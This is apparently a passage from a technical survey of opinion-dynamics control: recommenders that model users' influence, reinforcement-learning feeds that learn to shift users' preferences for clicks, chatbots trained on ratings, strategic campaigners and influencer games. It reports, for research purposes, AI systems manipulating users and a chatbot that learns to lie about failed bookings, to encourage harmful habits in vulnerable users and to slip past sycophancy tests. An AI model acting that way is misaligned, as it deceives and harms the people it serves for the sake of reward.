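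Suppose Fay and Gus each give a weight of 0.2 to the feed, 0.2 to a fixed outside influence, and 0.6 to the average of their two opinions. If the stance of Fay's item rises by 0.1 and stays there, her opinion eventually rises by 0.035, and Gus's rises by 0.015 because he talks to her. Dividing these changes by 0.1 gives the sensitivities of their opinions to Fay's item, 0.35 for Fay and 0.15 for Gus.

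Fay is now at 0.2 and sees items at 0.4, while Gus is at 0.6 and sees items at 0.8. Both click according to the extremity rule, $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 xp$. The moderate band is a single point, and $\rho=1$. If the stance of Fay's item rises slightly, the cost changes in three ways.

| Effect of raising the stance of Fay's item | Change in cost per unit of stance |
|---|---|
| Fay clicks more, because the item is more extreme | −0.10 |
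| Fay's opinion rises, which adds clicks and polarisation | +0.07 |
| Gus's opinion rises, which adds clicks and polarisation | +0.12 |
| Total | +0.09 |

The total is the slope of the cost. The controller multiplies it by a step size, subtracts the result from the stance, and limits the new value to the scale. With a step size of 0.5, Fay's next item is at 0.355. A controller that ignored her conversations with Gus would leave out the third effect, get a slope of −0.03, and raise her item to 0.415 instead of lowering it.

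### Estimating the missing quantities

The platform can't compute this table because it lacks the opinions, the sensitivities and the click rule. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate each of them, in this order.

1. The controller shows the same items for a while and records each user's click rate. A neural network converts the click rate and the stance into an estimated opinion. If the click rule were known, this would be simple algebra: a click rate of 0.54 on items at 0.4 implies an opinion of (2 × 0.54 − 1)/0.4 = 0.2.

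2. A Kalman filter estimates the sensitivities. This is a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Suppose it currently puts Gus's sensitivity to Fay's item at 0.05. After a rise of 0.1 in her item, it predicts that he will move by 0.005, but his estimated opinion moves by 0.015. If the filter gives its prediction and the measurement equal trust, it revises the sensitivity halfway towards the value that would explain the movement, from 0.05 to 0.10.

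3. The controller estimates the remaining slopes by small trial changes inside its own model of clicking. If the model predicts a click probability of 0.540 for Fay at a stance of 0.40 and 0.541 at 0.41, the slope is 0.1.

4. It combines these estimates as in the table, changes everyone's items, and starts again.

Opinion estimates get worse as the feed becomes more moderate. Under the extremity rule, a user clicks on half of all neutral items regardless of her opinion, so those clicks provide no information about it. With 100 items at stance 1, Fay's estimated opinion has a standard error of about 0.10. At stance 0.4 it is 0.25, and at 0.1 it is 1.0, which is half the width of the scale. A controller that moderates the feed therefore has to observe users for much longer to estimate their opinions as accurately.

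The neural network also has to learn how clicks relate to opinions from examples in which the opinions are known. Chandrasekaran and colleagues take these examples from users' ratings, so their statement that the recommender relies "solely" on click data applies only after training. A platform would need ratings that reveal users' positions on the issue, but a rating of an article may instead reflect how well it was written. The method also assumes that people click sincerely, whereas the users in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* follow a clicking policy.

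The filter needs deliberate variation in what people see. Suppose the feed always raises or lowers both items together. A joint rise of 0.1 moves Fay and Gus by 0.05 each, which fits equally well with sensitivities of 0.35 and 0.15 or with 0.50 and no conversation. To tell these apart, the platform has to change one item without the other. With $n$ users, it needs $n$ independent patterns of change. The controller's own adjustments shrink as it approaches the best items, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues add variation, in effect running a small, continuous experiment on users, to keep the estimates current.

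The controller also has to wait for opinions to settle before measuring them. Immediately after Fay's item rises by 0.1, her opinion has moved by 0.02 and Gus's hasn't moved. A controller that measured then would estimate that her item has no influence on him. By the fifth step, his opinion has moved by 0.013 of the eventual 0.015. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that opinions settle before the recommender acts again. This is plausible if people settle within days and the issue changes over months, but less so during an election campaign.

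### What the network information adds

The convergence theorem covers more than the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but it requires opinions to settle exponentially fast on a single steady state for each set of items and outside influences. Bounded-confidence models generally don't meet this condition, because a temporary item can permanently unite two camps, as it did with Ana, Ben and Carla. Even when the condition holds, the theorem concerns solutions that are best only among nearby alternatives.

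To test the design, Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 15 users whose opinions followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The network-aware controller got about 1.3% more engagement than a version without network information, and its polarisation penalty was about 9.3% lower. Because the penalty is a squared distance, that corresponds to a reduction of only about 5% in the typical distance from the moderate band.

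Fifteen users have 225 sensitivities between them, and a million would have a trillion. Most would be zero or nearly so, because most users never influence each other, but a platform would need a way to identify which ones to leave out, which the simulation doesn't address.

The sensitivities are useful for other goals too. If the platform sets $\rho$ to zero to maximize only clicks, the slope for Fay's item becomes −0.10 − 0.07 − 0.06 = −0.23. Without the sensitivities, the feed would use only the −0.10. Including them more than doubles the incentive to show Fay something more extreme, because the resulting changes in her opinion and Gus's would lead to more clicks.

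### When changing the user pays

Fay's controller uses people's sensitivities because its designers wrote them into the calculation. A reinforcement-learning system can come to exploit the same effect without anyone modelling it. It tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximises total reward over time. If an early recommendation makes later clicks more likely, the system can learn to make that recommendation even though it has no variable for the user's opinion.

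Sources differ on how widely platforms use these methods. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to integrate them. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they "remain largely experimental" and are not yet widely deployed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two stages. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect a user's hidden preferences and doing so would raise its expected reward. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This comparison is precise, but it requires retraining the system in a world without that effect, which is possible only in simulation. The definition is also neutral about harm, so it covers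 both a feed that radicalises someone and one that awakens an interest in astronomy, provided each did so because it raised the expected reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 political recommendations to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source, and the five users in training range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on her own side's items by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability cannot exceed 0.75. They based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase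 polarisation.

If the factor is always 1.1, a feed that shows the strong-left user only left-wing items gets 12 expected clicks. A feed that starts with seven right-wing items gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks on the first of them, but by the eighth item her click probability has reached the limit of 0.75, so its expected total is 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95.

The system that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained found this strategy through Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences, then spent the second quarter showing mainly right-wing items despite the poor response. For the rest of the session it collected clicks on left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose preferences the simulation doesn't allow it to change, it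 showed items the user liked. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also report similar rewards for a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate so far. They infer that a platform could have got the clicks without the tampering. However, ten random items include about three from the opposing side, which is enough to raise the strong-left user from 0.40 to 0.53 if the factor is 1.1. The alternative therefore also gained from polarisation, though by accident, and its rewards don't show what a policy that left users unchanged would earn.

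The result depends on the assumption that showing people the other side makes them more partisan. Under the averaging rules in earlier sections, the second phase would pull a left-wing user towards the centre and reduce later clicks. But whichever rule describes how users change, a system that learns from long-run clicks will exploit it.

### Comparing recommenders by the people they produce

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ask how a platform could detect such changes before it deploys a new recommender. They train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. From these records, the network infers each user's preferences and learns how they change over time. The platform can then simulate the same users under a recommender that no one has used yet.

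All the users were simulated, so that the inferred preferences could be checked against true ones. A user's preferences point in a direction on a circle, and she values an item more the closer it lies to that direction. She usually, but not always, picks the item she values most from a list. All users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender that moves them there can earn more engagement. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

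Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had initially, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown random items. They call the last set "natural". In the table, a short-horizon recommender maximises the immediate reward and a long-horizon one uses reinforcement learning. The penalised versions maximise the three scores together instead of the first alone.

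| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by moving users strongly towards one region of the circle. The items it recommended had almost no value by users' initial standards. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to where they began.

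Engagement with the penalised recommender was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender and 8% lower than with the unpenalised short-horizon one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform would not consider a 30% loss slight. The penalised recommender had the highest total of the three scores, as expected, since it was trained to maximise that total. These results show that the penalty can restrain a recommender, but they don't establish whether the three scores capture what is good for users.

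A real platform couldn't check its estimates against users' true preferences, so the accuracy of the learned model matters. When Carroll and colleagues trained the unpenalised long-horizon recommender inside the learned model, the model estimated its total score at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it greatly overestimated the score of the recommender that changed people most. This is a likely weakness of the approach, because a recommender that changes users in new ways makes them less like the users in the model's training data.

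### Chatbots trained on ratings

A chatbot can be a controller of the same kind. Its replies are the control input, the user's rating is the measurement, and each round of retraining revises the rule that connects them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built such a loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and ran it again.

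The experiments used 128,000 opening situations of four types. In the first, the user talks about a personal problem, such as a temptation to return to drugs, and approves of encouragement. In the second, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking system fails and the user can't see the failure. In the third, the user asks whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, the user asks about politics.

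Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage destructive habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices. Before training, it already tended to agree with users' politics, and afterward it also agreed with extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the personal-problem experiment with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful responses. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the description of their character and to harm only them. Such a small group matters because treating it differently still raises the average reward. Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as −1, and that the 2% like bad advice and dislike good advice,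 while everyone else has the opposite preferences. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone bad advice earns −0.96. Giving each group the advice it likes earns 1.00, and the extra 0.04 is enough to affect what the chatbot learns.

The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model.

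Most of these users don't change during the conversation. The chatbot learns what they will reward, so it is closer to Rossi and colleagues' click-counting feed than to a feed that deliberately changes people. The exception is the question about trying something harmful, where the chatbot's advice affects what the user does, and the result affects her later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they made this setting unrealistic, since the simulated user always enjoys the harmful choice. Measuring how far chatbots change real people's opinions requires experiments, which a later section covers.

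Later work has concentrated on sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often increases when models are trained on people's preferences between answers, although this training is meant to improve behaviour. It attributes the increase to flaws in those preferences. It also cites a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a deployed model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

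Standard formulas for this kind of training show how a mild bias among raters can grow. Suppose people compare an answer that endorses a user's mistake with one that corrects it, and prefer the endorsement 62% of the time. The usual statistical model of such comparisons then gives endorsement a reward advantage of about 0.5. Training multiplies the original odds of endorsement by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. At $\beta=0.25$, a model that originally endorsed 20% of mistakes ends up endorsing 65%. This can happen without the raters being deceived or changing their minds.

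### Remedies and their limits

A penalty on preference shifts needs a baseline to measure them from. A user's initial preferences are the simplest choice, but using them penalizes every change, including those the user would have made anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who develops an interest in politics on her own, but whom such a system would still treat as uninterested. To avoid this, Carroll and colleagues introduced natural preferences, which are ideally those people would develop with access to all content and unlimited capacity to take it in. They used random recommendations to approximate these conditions.

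Random items also influence people, as in the model by Rossi and colleagues. If four fifths of a catalogue leans one way, about four fifths of the random items will too, and the penalty then favours recommenders that push users in that direction. Mariano and Frasca's baseline is the opinions users would hold without any recommender. This avoids the influence of the catalogue, but nobody can observe those opinions on a platform where everyone uses the recommender.

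Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later rewards. A recommender that maximizes only the next click has no reason to show a left-wing user a right-wing item that she will probably ignore. But a short-horizon recommender still changes people as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues' version moved users in the same direction as their long-horizon one, though less far. Sprenger and colleagues' greedy controller did the same to Dora. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate users in conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get significantly worse.

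Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several recommenders, each representing a different group. Those representing creators or society at large could plan ahead, but the one representing the user could not. This limits the goals of the planning, but a recommender that plans on behalf of creators may still serve them better by changing what users want.

A platform could also ask for ratings later. Williams and colleagues note that people may approve of a reply whose harm appears only later. The false booking is the clearest case, because a traveller asked after the departure date would give a very different rating. But when the request is delayed, fewer people respond and it is harder to tell which reply they are judging. De Pasquale and colleagues say that sparse data and delayed feedback make it difficult for recommenders to optimise for long-term satisfaction.

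Later ratings help when the user was missing information, but not when the system has changed what she values. If months of agreement from the system have made her political views more extreme, she may rate those conversations more highly afterwards than she did at the time, because she now judges them by the views they produced.

### Which preferences count

Suppose a listener values folk songs at 0.6 and jazz at 0.2. A feed that plays only folk doesn't change her tastes, but one that plays only jazz eventually leads her to value jazz at 0.9 and folk at 0.3. The value of each feed's later recommendations depends on whether they are judged by her original tastes or her changed ones.

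| Judged by | Folk feed | Jazz feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The preferences she has under that feed | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The preferences the jazz feed gives her | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A platform that maximises engagement uses the middle row and chooses jazz, although her initial preferences favour folk. Many people would side with the platform and be glad of the new taste. If the feed played conspiracy theories instead of jazz, the numbers could be exactly the same, but most people would side with her earlier self. People distinguish the two cases by judging how she changed and what she came to like, and neither clicks nor ratings contain that judgment.

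Carroll and colleagues respond to this by hedging, adding the scores together with equal weights. They reason that the value of a preference shift is uncertain but should not be set to zero, as current systems implicitly do. In the listener's case, adding the first two rows gives folk 1.2 and jazz 1.1, so the folk feed wins narrowly. If the jazz feed had raised her taste for jazz to 1.1 instead of 0.9, jazz would have won. A feed can therefore win because it causes a large shift, provided the shift makes the person pleased enough with what she gets. A firm limit on how far preferences may move would avoid this, but someone would still have to choose the limit and the starting point from which to measure it.

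In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users choose their own next preferences by weighing what they value now against what they expect the recommender to offer. The recommender changes their preferences only because they find it convenient to want what is available. Carroll and colleagues classify the resulting shift as potentially unwanted, but in the economic theory that the simulation borrows, it is also the user's own decision.

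## Strategic agents who choose what to say and who hears it

A strategic agent joins a conversation and states whatever opinion will move the others towards a goal, whereas a feed or a chatbot influences people from outside their conversations. Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, noted that people in hundreds of simulation studies had influenced one another, but never on purpose. They asked which opinion someone should pretend to hold, and when. The other people in their model take every stated opinion as sincere; the next section covers audiences who suspect otherwise.

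### The campaign problem

In what Hegselmann and colleagues call the campaign problem, voters follow the bounded-confidence rule and ignore any opinion more than $\varepsilon$ from their own. A single strategic agent states one opinion per period, anywhere between 0 and 1, and voters within $\varepsilon$ of it count it as one more opinion in their average. The agent knows how many periods the campaign will last and wants as many voters as possible to end inside a target interval.

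The interval represents a vote or a purchase. Suppose three parties stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and everyone votes for the nearest. The middle party gets everyone between 0.375 and 0.625, so its campaigner wants voters in that interval on election day and doesn't care where they were before.

For example, a listener at 0.5 with a confidence distance of 0.2 ignores a message at 0.9, because it is 0.4 away. But a message at 0.7 is just within range, and she moves halfway to it, to 0.6. A message at 0.8 then moves her to 0.7. In the third period, the message at 0.9 that she first ignored is within range, and it moves her to 0.8.

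Nine listeners who all start at 0.5 are much harder to move. Each now averages ten opinions, nine of them from the group, so a message at 0.7 moves them only to (9 × 0.5 + 0.7)/10 = 0.52. At 0.02 per period, they need fifteen periods to reach 0.8, while the message rises from 0.70 to 0.98. In general, a single message moves $n$ people who share an opinion by at most $\varepsilon/(n+1)$, so their agreement limits the message's influence even though none of them is stubborn.

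Hegselmann and colleagues proved that a strategic agent can eventually bring all $n$ voters into the target interval, provided that the starting opinions and the target lie at least $\varepsilon$ from the ends of the scale. The agent needs at most $(2n+1)/\varepsilon + 2$ periods, which is 97 periods for nine voters and a confidence distance of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It is harder to determine how many voters a shorter campaign can win.

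### Small changes in a message

A message has more effect the further it is from the listener's opinion, up to the edge of her range, and none beyond it. For the listener at 0.5, the most effective message is 0.70, and a message at 0.701 has no effect.

With several listeners, such a jump can decide the outcome for the whole group. One listener might start at 0.5 and another at 0.9, too far apart to hear each other. A message at 0.70 reaches both and moves them to 0.6 and 0.8. They can now hear each other, and in the next period they agree on 0.7 without another message. A message at 0.69 reaches only the first listener, who moves to 0.595. The second stays at 0.9, and the two never agree unless another message arrives.

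This sensitivity also causes errors in simulations, because computers store most fractions only approximately and can give the wrong answer when checking whether 0.6 and 0.4 are within 0.2 of each other. Hegselmann and colleagues show a simulation of six evenly spaced voters in which one such error makes the result asymmetric from the first step. The same kind of error affected their own early work, where a campaign that seemed to win ten of eleven voters won four when they recalculated it with exact fractions.

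### The benchmark with eleven voters

Their benchmark has eleven voters, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The confidence distance is 0.15, the target interval runs from 0.375 to 0.625, and the campaign lasts up to ten periods. They picked these numbers because the case seemed simple, and expected to move on quickly to larger groups.

| Length of campaign | Most voters a campaign can win |
|---|---|
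| 1 period | 3 |
| 2 periods | 4 |
| 3 periods | 5 |
| 4, 5 or 6 periods | 6 |
| 7, 8 or 9 periods | between 8 and 11 |
| 10 periods | 11 |

The exact results come from mixed-integer linear programming, which describes a problem with linear equations and yes-or-no variables, such as whether one voter is within range of another. A solver can then prove that no better campaign exists. Because the solver is slightly inexact, Hegselmann and colleagues used two versions of the problem. One excluded campaigns that depended on borderline cases at the edge of someone's range, so any campaign it produced would work. The other let the solver count borderline cases as either in or out of range, so the true maximum could not exceed its answer. When both versions gave the same answer, that was the true maximum. For six periods, the second version took almost 33 hours to solve.

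They also tried three methods that look for good campaigns without proving that they are the best. One restricts messages to the centre of the target or the edge of a voter's range on the side towards the target. That leaves twelve choices per period, or about 62 billion campaigns over ten periods. This method found a campaign that won all eleven voters. With four periods, its campaign won only five voters, but it won six when the researchers moved the messages inwards by a millionth.

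A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best campaigns found so far, won at most nine voters in ten periods, and it needed careful tuning to reach nine. Such algorithms work well when good solutions resemble one another, but here a small change to a good campaign often makes it a bad one.

Model predictive control did worse, winning six voters when it planned three periods ahead and eight when it planned four or five ahead. Each plan was the best for its horizon, so a campaign that wins everybody must include moves that look like mistakes even to someone planning five periods ahead. In Sprenger and colleagues' networks, by contrast, a controller that didn't plan at all usually came close to the best result.

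Extra time can also reduce the number of voters won. In one of five random variations on the benchmark, the best campaign won five voters with two periods, three with three and seven with four. The voters keep influencing one another, and the strategic agent can't keep their opinions fixed until election day.

The problem is hard to solve because people's attention has a cut-off. When every voter instead averages all opinions with equal weight, as in DeGroot's model, the group agrees near 0.5 after one step whatever the strategic agent says, so the solver finishes within seconds.

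### The moral and political concerns

Hegselmann and colleagues ask whether their work puts the manipulation of public opinion on the research agenda. They call this a very serious concern and give several replies. The strategic agent can only make public statements. A campaign can spread truth as well as lies, and people who promote measles vaccination also have to decide whom to address and in what order. "Control" is the usual technical term for such problems, whatever the purpose. Professional disinformation agencies already exist and learn from experience, so the public should know what these agencies could do.

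The last reply is the strongest, but it holds only if the knowledge is useful to a defender. The benchmark results are hard for either side to use because they require everyone's exact opinion and confidence distance, and an error of a millionth can lose a voter. The authors say they study an artificial society, and they don't claim that their conclusions apply to real campaigns.

Their strategic agent states opinions without regard to truth, and they suggest that anyone who objects could require stated opinions to stay close to sincere ones. This rule might restrain the agent very little. Suppose its sincere opinion is 0.8 and its stated opinions must be within 0.1 of that. The messages at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 that moved the single listener are all still allowed. For the nine listeners, the rule caps the message at 0.9, which lengthens the campaign from fifteen periods to seventeen.

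### Uniting people and driving them apart

In *Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics* (Kurz, 2018), several strategic agents may act together, and opinions can be any real number. One strategic agent is enough to bring any group to consensus in a finite number of periods. Driving people apart can take more strategic agents, but with enough of them and enough time, they can move any two differing opinions as far apart as they like. They can never separate two people who hold exactly the same opinion, because those two always hear the same things.

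The number of messages can determine whether strategic agents separate two listeners. Suppose the confidence distance is 0.2 and the listeners are at 0.50 and 0.51. A message at 0.30 reaches only the first, and a message at 0.71 reaches only the second. With one such message on each side, the listeners move to 0.437 and 0.573. If the strategic agents repeat this, always speaking from the outer edge of each listener's range, the gap approaches 0.2 but never exceeds it, because the listeners keep pulling each other back. With two messages on each side, the gap is 0.205 after one period, so the listeners can no longer hear each other and the strategic agents can move them separately.

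A looser group is easier to break up. Kurz considers a chain of $n$ people spaced exactly one confidence distance apart, which takes about $5n/6$ periods to settle without strategic agents. With one strategic agent, the time grows no faster than $n^{3/4}$, so a chain with sixteen times as many people takes at most about eight times as long, instead of sixteen. With $9n$ strategic agents, any group of $n$ people settles within two periods.

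A group can settle without reaching general agreement. It has settled once everyone either shares an opinion with the people in range or has nobody else in range. In Kurz's construction, the single strategic agent makes the chain settle faster by cutting it into small groups that each agree internally. The result for $9n$ agents also depends on gathering people into separate camps, so a campaigner who wanted general agreement could not use either method.

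All these results assume that people ignore distant opinions. Kozitsin (2022), in *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models*, warns that a control designed for one opinion model may fail if people follow another. For example, suppose the same listener at 0.5 hears 0.9 three times. If she moves halfway towards anything she hears, she ends at 0.85, slightly further than the gradual sequence takes her. If she follows bounded confidence, the repeated message has no effect, and if distant opinions repel her, it pushes her away from 0.9.

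Kozitsin's own model can represent all three cases because it is a table of the probabilities that a person who holds one opinion and hears another will move to a third. Researchers could estimate these probabilities from records that follow the same people over time. The controller chooses which opinions a fixed number of stubborn agents express. Kozitsin shows that a best choice always exists, though several campaigns may be equally good.

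### Changing who hears whom

A platform can also steer opinion by changing only how much people hear from one another. In *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024) studied a controller that gradually strengthens or weakens links to try to bring everyone to agreement on a chosen value.

The controller can only bring people to agree on an opinion within the group's current range, because averaging never takes anybody outside it. Ana, Ben and Carla from the first section start at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, so no rewiring can make them agree on 0.05. The range also shrinks over time. Suppose the target is 0.12. Only Ana starts below it, and under DeGroot's rule her first conversation with Ben takes her to 0.25, which puts the target out of reach. The controller has to weaken Ana's link to Ben before she moves, but Nugent and colleagues assume that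 links change at a limited speed. They prove that for any target between the two extremes, some starting opinions and links make success impossible.

They also prove that success is possible if links can weaken fast enough, the target lies strictly inside the starting range of opinions, and no gap between neighbouring opinions is too wide for influence to cross. The speed required by the proof is very conservative. In one of their examples it is about 1,200, but a speed of 1 was enough.

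The construction behind this proof practically erases the original network, so the paper also tests a gentler rule. The rule compares the target with the average opinion, weighted by influence. If the average is too high, everyone below it gains influence and everyone above it loses influence. In 10,000 simulations on a scale from −1 to 1, the group always reached consensus, but it reliably reached the target only when the target was between about −0.5 and 0.5. More extreme targets probably fell outside the shrinking range of opinions before the rule could take effect. The simulations used a form of influence that weakens with distance but never disappears, so a permanent split was unlikely from the start.

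*Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks* (Albi, Calzola and Piu, 2025) models a network in which links depend on popularity. Each person has an opinion and a number of contacts, and when two people interact, the one with fewer contacts changes their opinion more. In the paper's test, leaders start with 200 to 250 contacts and followers with 10 to 90. When a leader with 225 contacts meets a follower with 50, the formula gives the leader's opinion a weight of 0.99 and the follower's 0.01.

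But popularity also depends on opinion, because people near the average view tend to gain contacts and people far from it tend to lose them. The leaders start around 0.5 and make up a quarter of the population, while the followers start around −0.5, so the average is −0.25. The leaders are farther from it than the followers and tend to lose contacts. People more than 0.8 apart also don't influence each other, so a leader at 0.5 has no effect on a follower at −0.5. Albi and colleagues therefore use two controls, one that protects the leaders' contacts and another that holds their opinions near a target. They report that controls of this kind can reduce polarisation, bring about consensus or guide the distribution of opinions.

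### A platform that tries to reduce disagreement

*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) studies a platform that adjusts the links between users so that they see posts they agree with, on the assumption that this keeps them engaged. Unlike the controllers of Nugent and colleagues and of Albi and colleagues, the platform has no target opinion. It chooses whose posts people see, whereas the recommenders in earlier sections that optimize for clicks choose items.

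Users follow a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model in which each user $i$ gives their initial opinion a weight of 1 and each neighbour $j$ a weight of $w_{ij}$. Disagreement is the sum of $w_{ij}(z_i-z_j)^2$ over all links, where $z_i$ is user $i$'s settled opinion. Polarisation is the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. In each round, users' opinions settle, and then the platform changes the weights to minimise disagreement with those opinions held fixed. It may not change any user's total weight, and a limit $\epsilon$ restricts how far the whole network may depart from the original.

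Chitra and Musco ran this on a network of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi elections and one of 556 Reddit users who posted about politics. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, polarisation rose about 60-fold on Twitter and about 700-fold on Reddit. On the Reddit network, disagreement also rose unless $\epsilon$ was at least 0.7, even though the platform's goal was to reduce it.

Two equal camps with initial opinions of 1 and −1 show how this can happen. If each person's links to the other camp have a total weight of $w$, the camps settle at $\pm 1/(1+2w)$, however strong the links inside each camp are. The next table shows polarisation and disagreement per pair of opponents as the platform moves weight from links between the camps to links within them.

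| Weight between camps | Settled opinions | Polarisation | Disagreement the platform expected | Disagreement after opinions settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.09 | 0.02 | – | 0.17 |
| 2 | ±0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 1.39 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At every step, the platform expects less disagreement because it evaluates the new weights using the old opinions. But weakening the links between the camps lets their opinions move apart. Disagreement rises until the camps have so little contact that there is hardly any disagreement left to count. The Reddit result fits this pattern, since disagreement was higher for moderate changes.

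Chitra and Musco call the first row's condition fragile consensus, in which a network can look united although a modest loss of links between its camps would divide it. They proved that large random networks with two camps behave the same way, up to constant factors, so polarisation depends on the links between the camps and hardly at all on those within them.

The 700-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds because it started from a very low level. On this measure, the polarisation of 556 people can't exceed 556, so the Reddit users must have started at about 0.8 or less, a typical distance of under 0.04 from the average on a scale from −1 to 1. Their initial opinions are also uncertain, because Chitra and Musco estimated current opinions from the sentiment of posts, ran the model backwards to get initial ones, and cut off values beyond −1 or 1. The experiment shows what the model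 implies for networks with realistic links, but it doesn't measure what a platform did to these users.

They also report a remedy. A small change to the platform's objective greatly reduced the effect and raised disagreement by at most 5%.

### Two influencers with opposed targets

Most public arguments have more than one campaigner. Albi and colleagues find that, in a simplified version of their model, if controllers steer different parts of a population with equal strength, the average opinion settles at the average of their targets, weighted by the share of people each one steers. With 60% of people steered towards 0.5 and 40% towards −0.5, it settles at 0.1. Stronger steering on both sides makes it reach the same value sooner.

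Game theory describes what happens when controllers respond to one another, which the previous ones don't. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, anticipating that the other will see the choice and choose their own best response.

Suppose Pia wants a listener's opinion to be 1, and Quentin wants it to be −1. The listener starts at 0.3, keeps a weight of 0.6 on that opinion, and gives 0.2 to each influencer's message, so she settles at

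$$x = 0.18 + 0.2\,u + 0.2\,v,$$

where $u$ is Pia's message and $v$ is Quentin's. Both want to get close to their target, but extreme messages cost them credibility. Pia's total cost is $(1-x)^2 + 0.4u^2$ and Quentin's is $(1+x)^2 + 0.4v^2$.

Setting the slope of each cost to zero gives the best responses, $u = 0.5(1-x)$ and $v = -0.5(1+x)$. Putting both into the listener's equation gives $x = 0.18 - 0.2x$, so her opinion at the Nash equilibrium is 0.15.

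If Pia commits first, she has to allow for Quentin's reaction. When she raises her message by 0.1, the listener's opinion rises by 0.018 instead of 0.020, because Quentin pushes back a little harder. Pia therefore chooses a milder message.

| | Pia's message | Quentin's message | Listener's opinion | Pia's cost | Quentin's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay neutral | 0 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.672 | 1.392 |
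| Only Pia campaigns | 0.373 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.611 | 1.574 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.425 | −0.575 | 0.150 | 0.795 | 1.455 |
| Pia commits first | 0.389 | −0.572 | 0.144 | 0.794 | 1.438 |

Pia and Quentin would both be better off if neither campaigned. But each gains by campaigning if the other stays neutral, so both campaign, and together they move the listener's opinion by only 0.03. Someone who tracked only the listener's opinion might conclude that neither message had any effect, although her opinion would move by about 0.1 if either influencer stopped.

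The solution is easy to find because the listener responds smoothly. Under bounded confidence, the best answer to a rival's message can jump, just as the listener's response does. Hegselmann and colleagues leave open the campaign problem with several strategic agents, including whether equilibria exist and whether a radical or a moderate position is easier to campaign for.

### Adversaries and defenders

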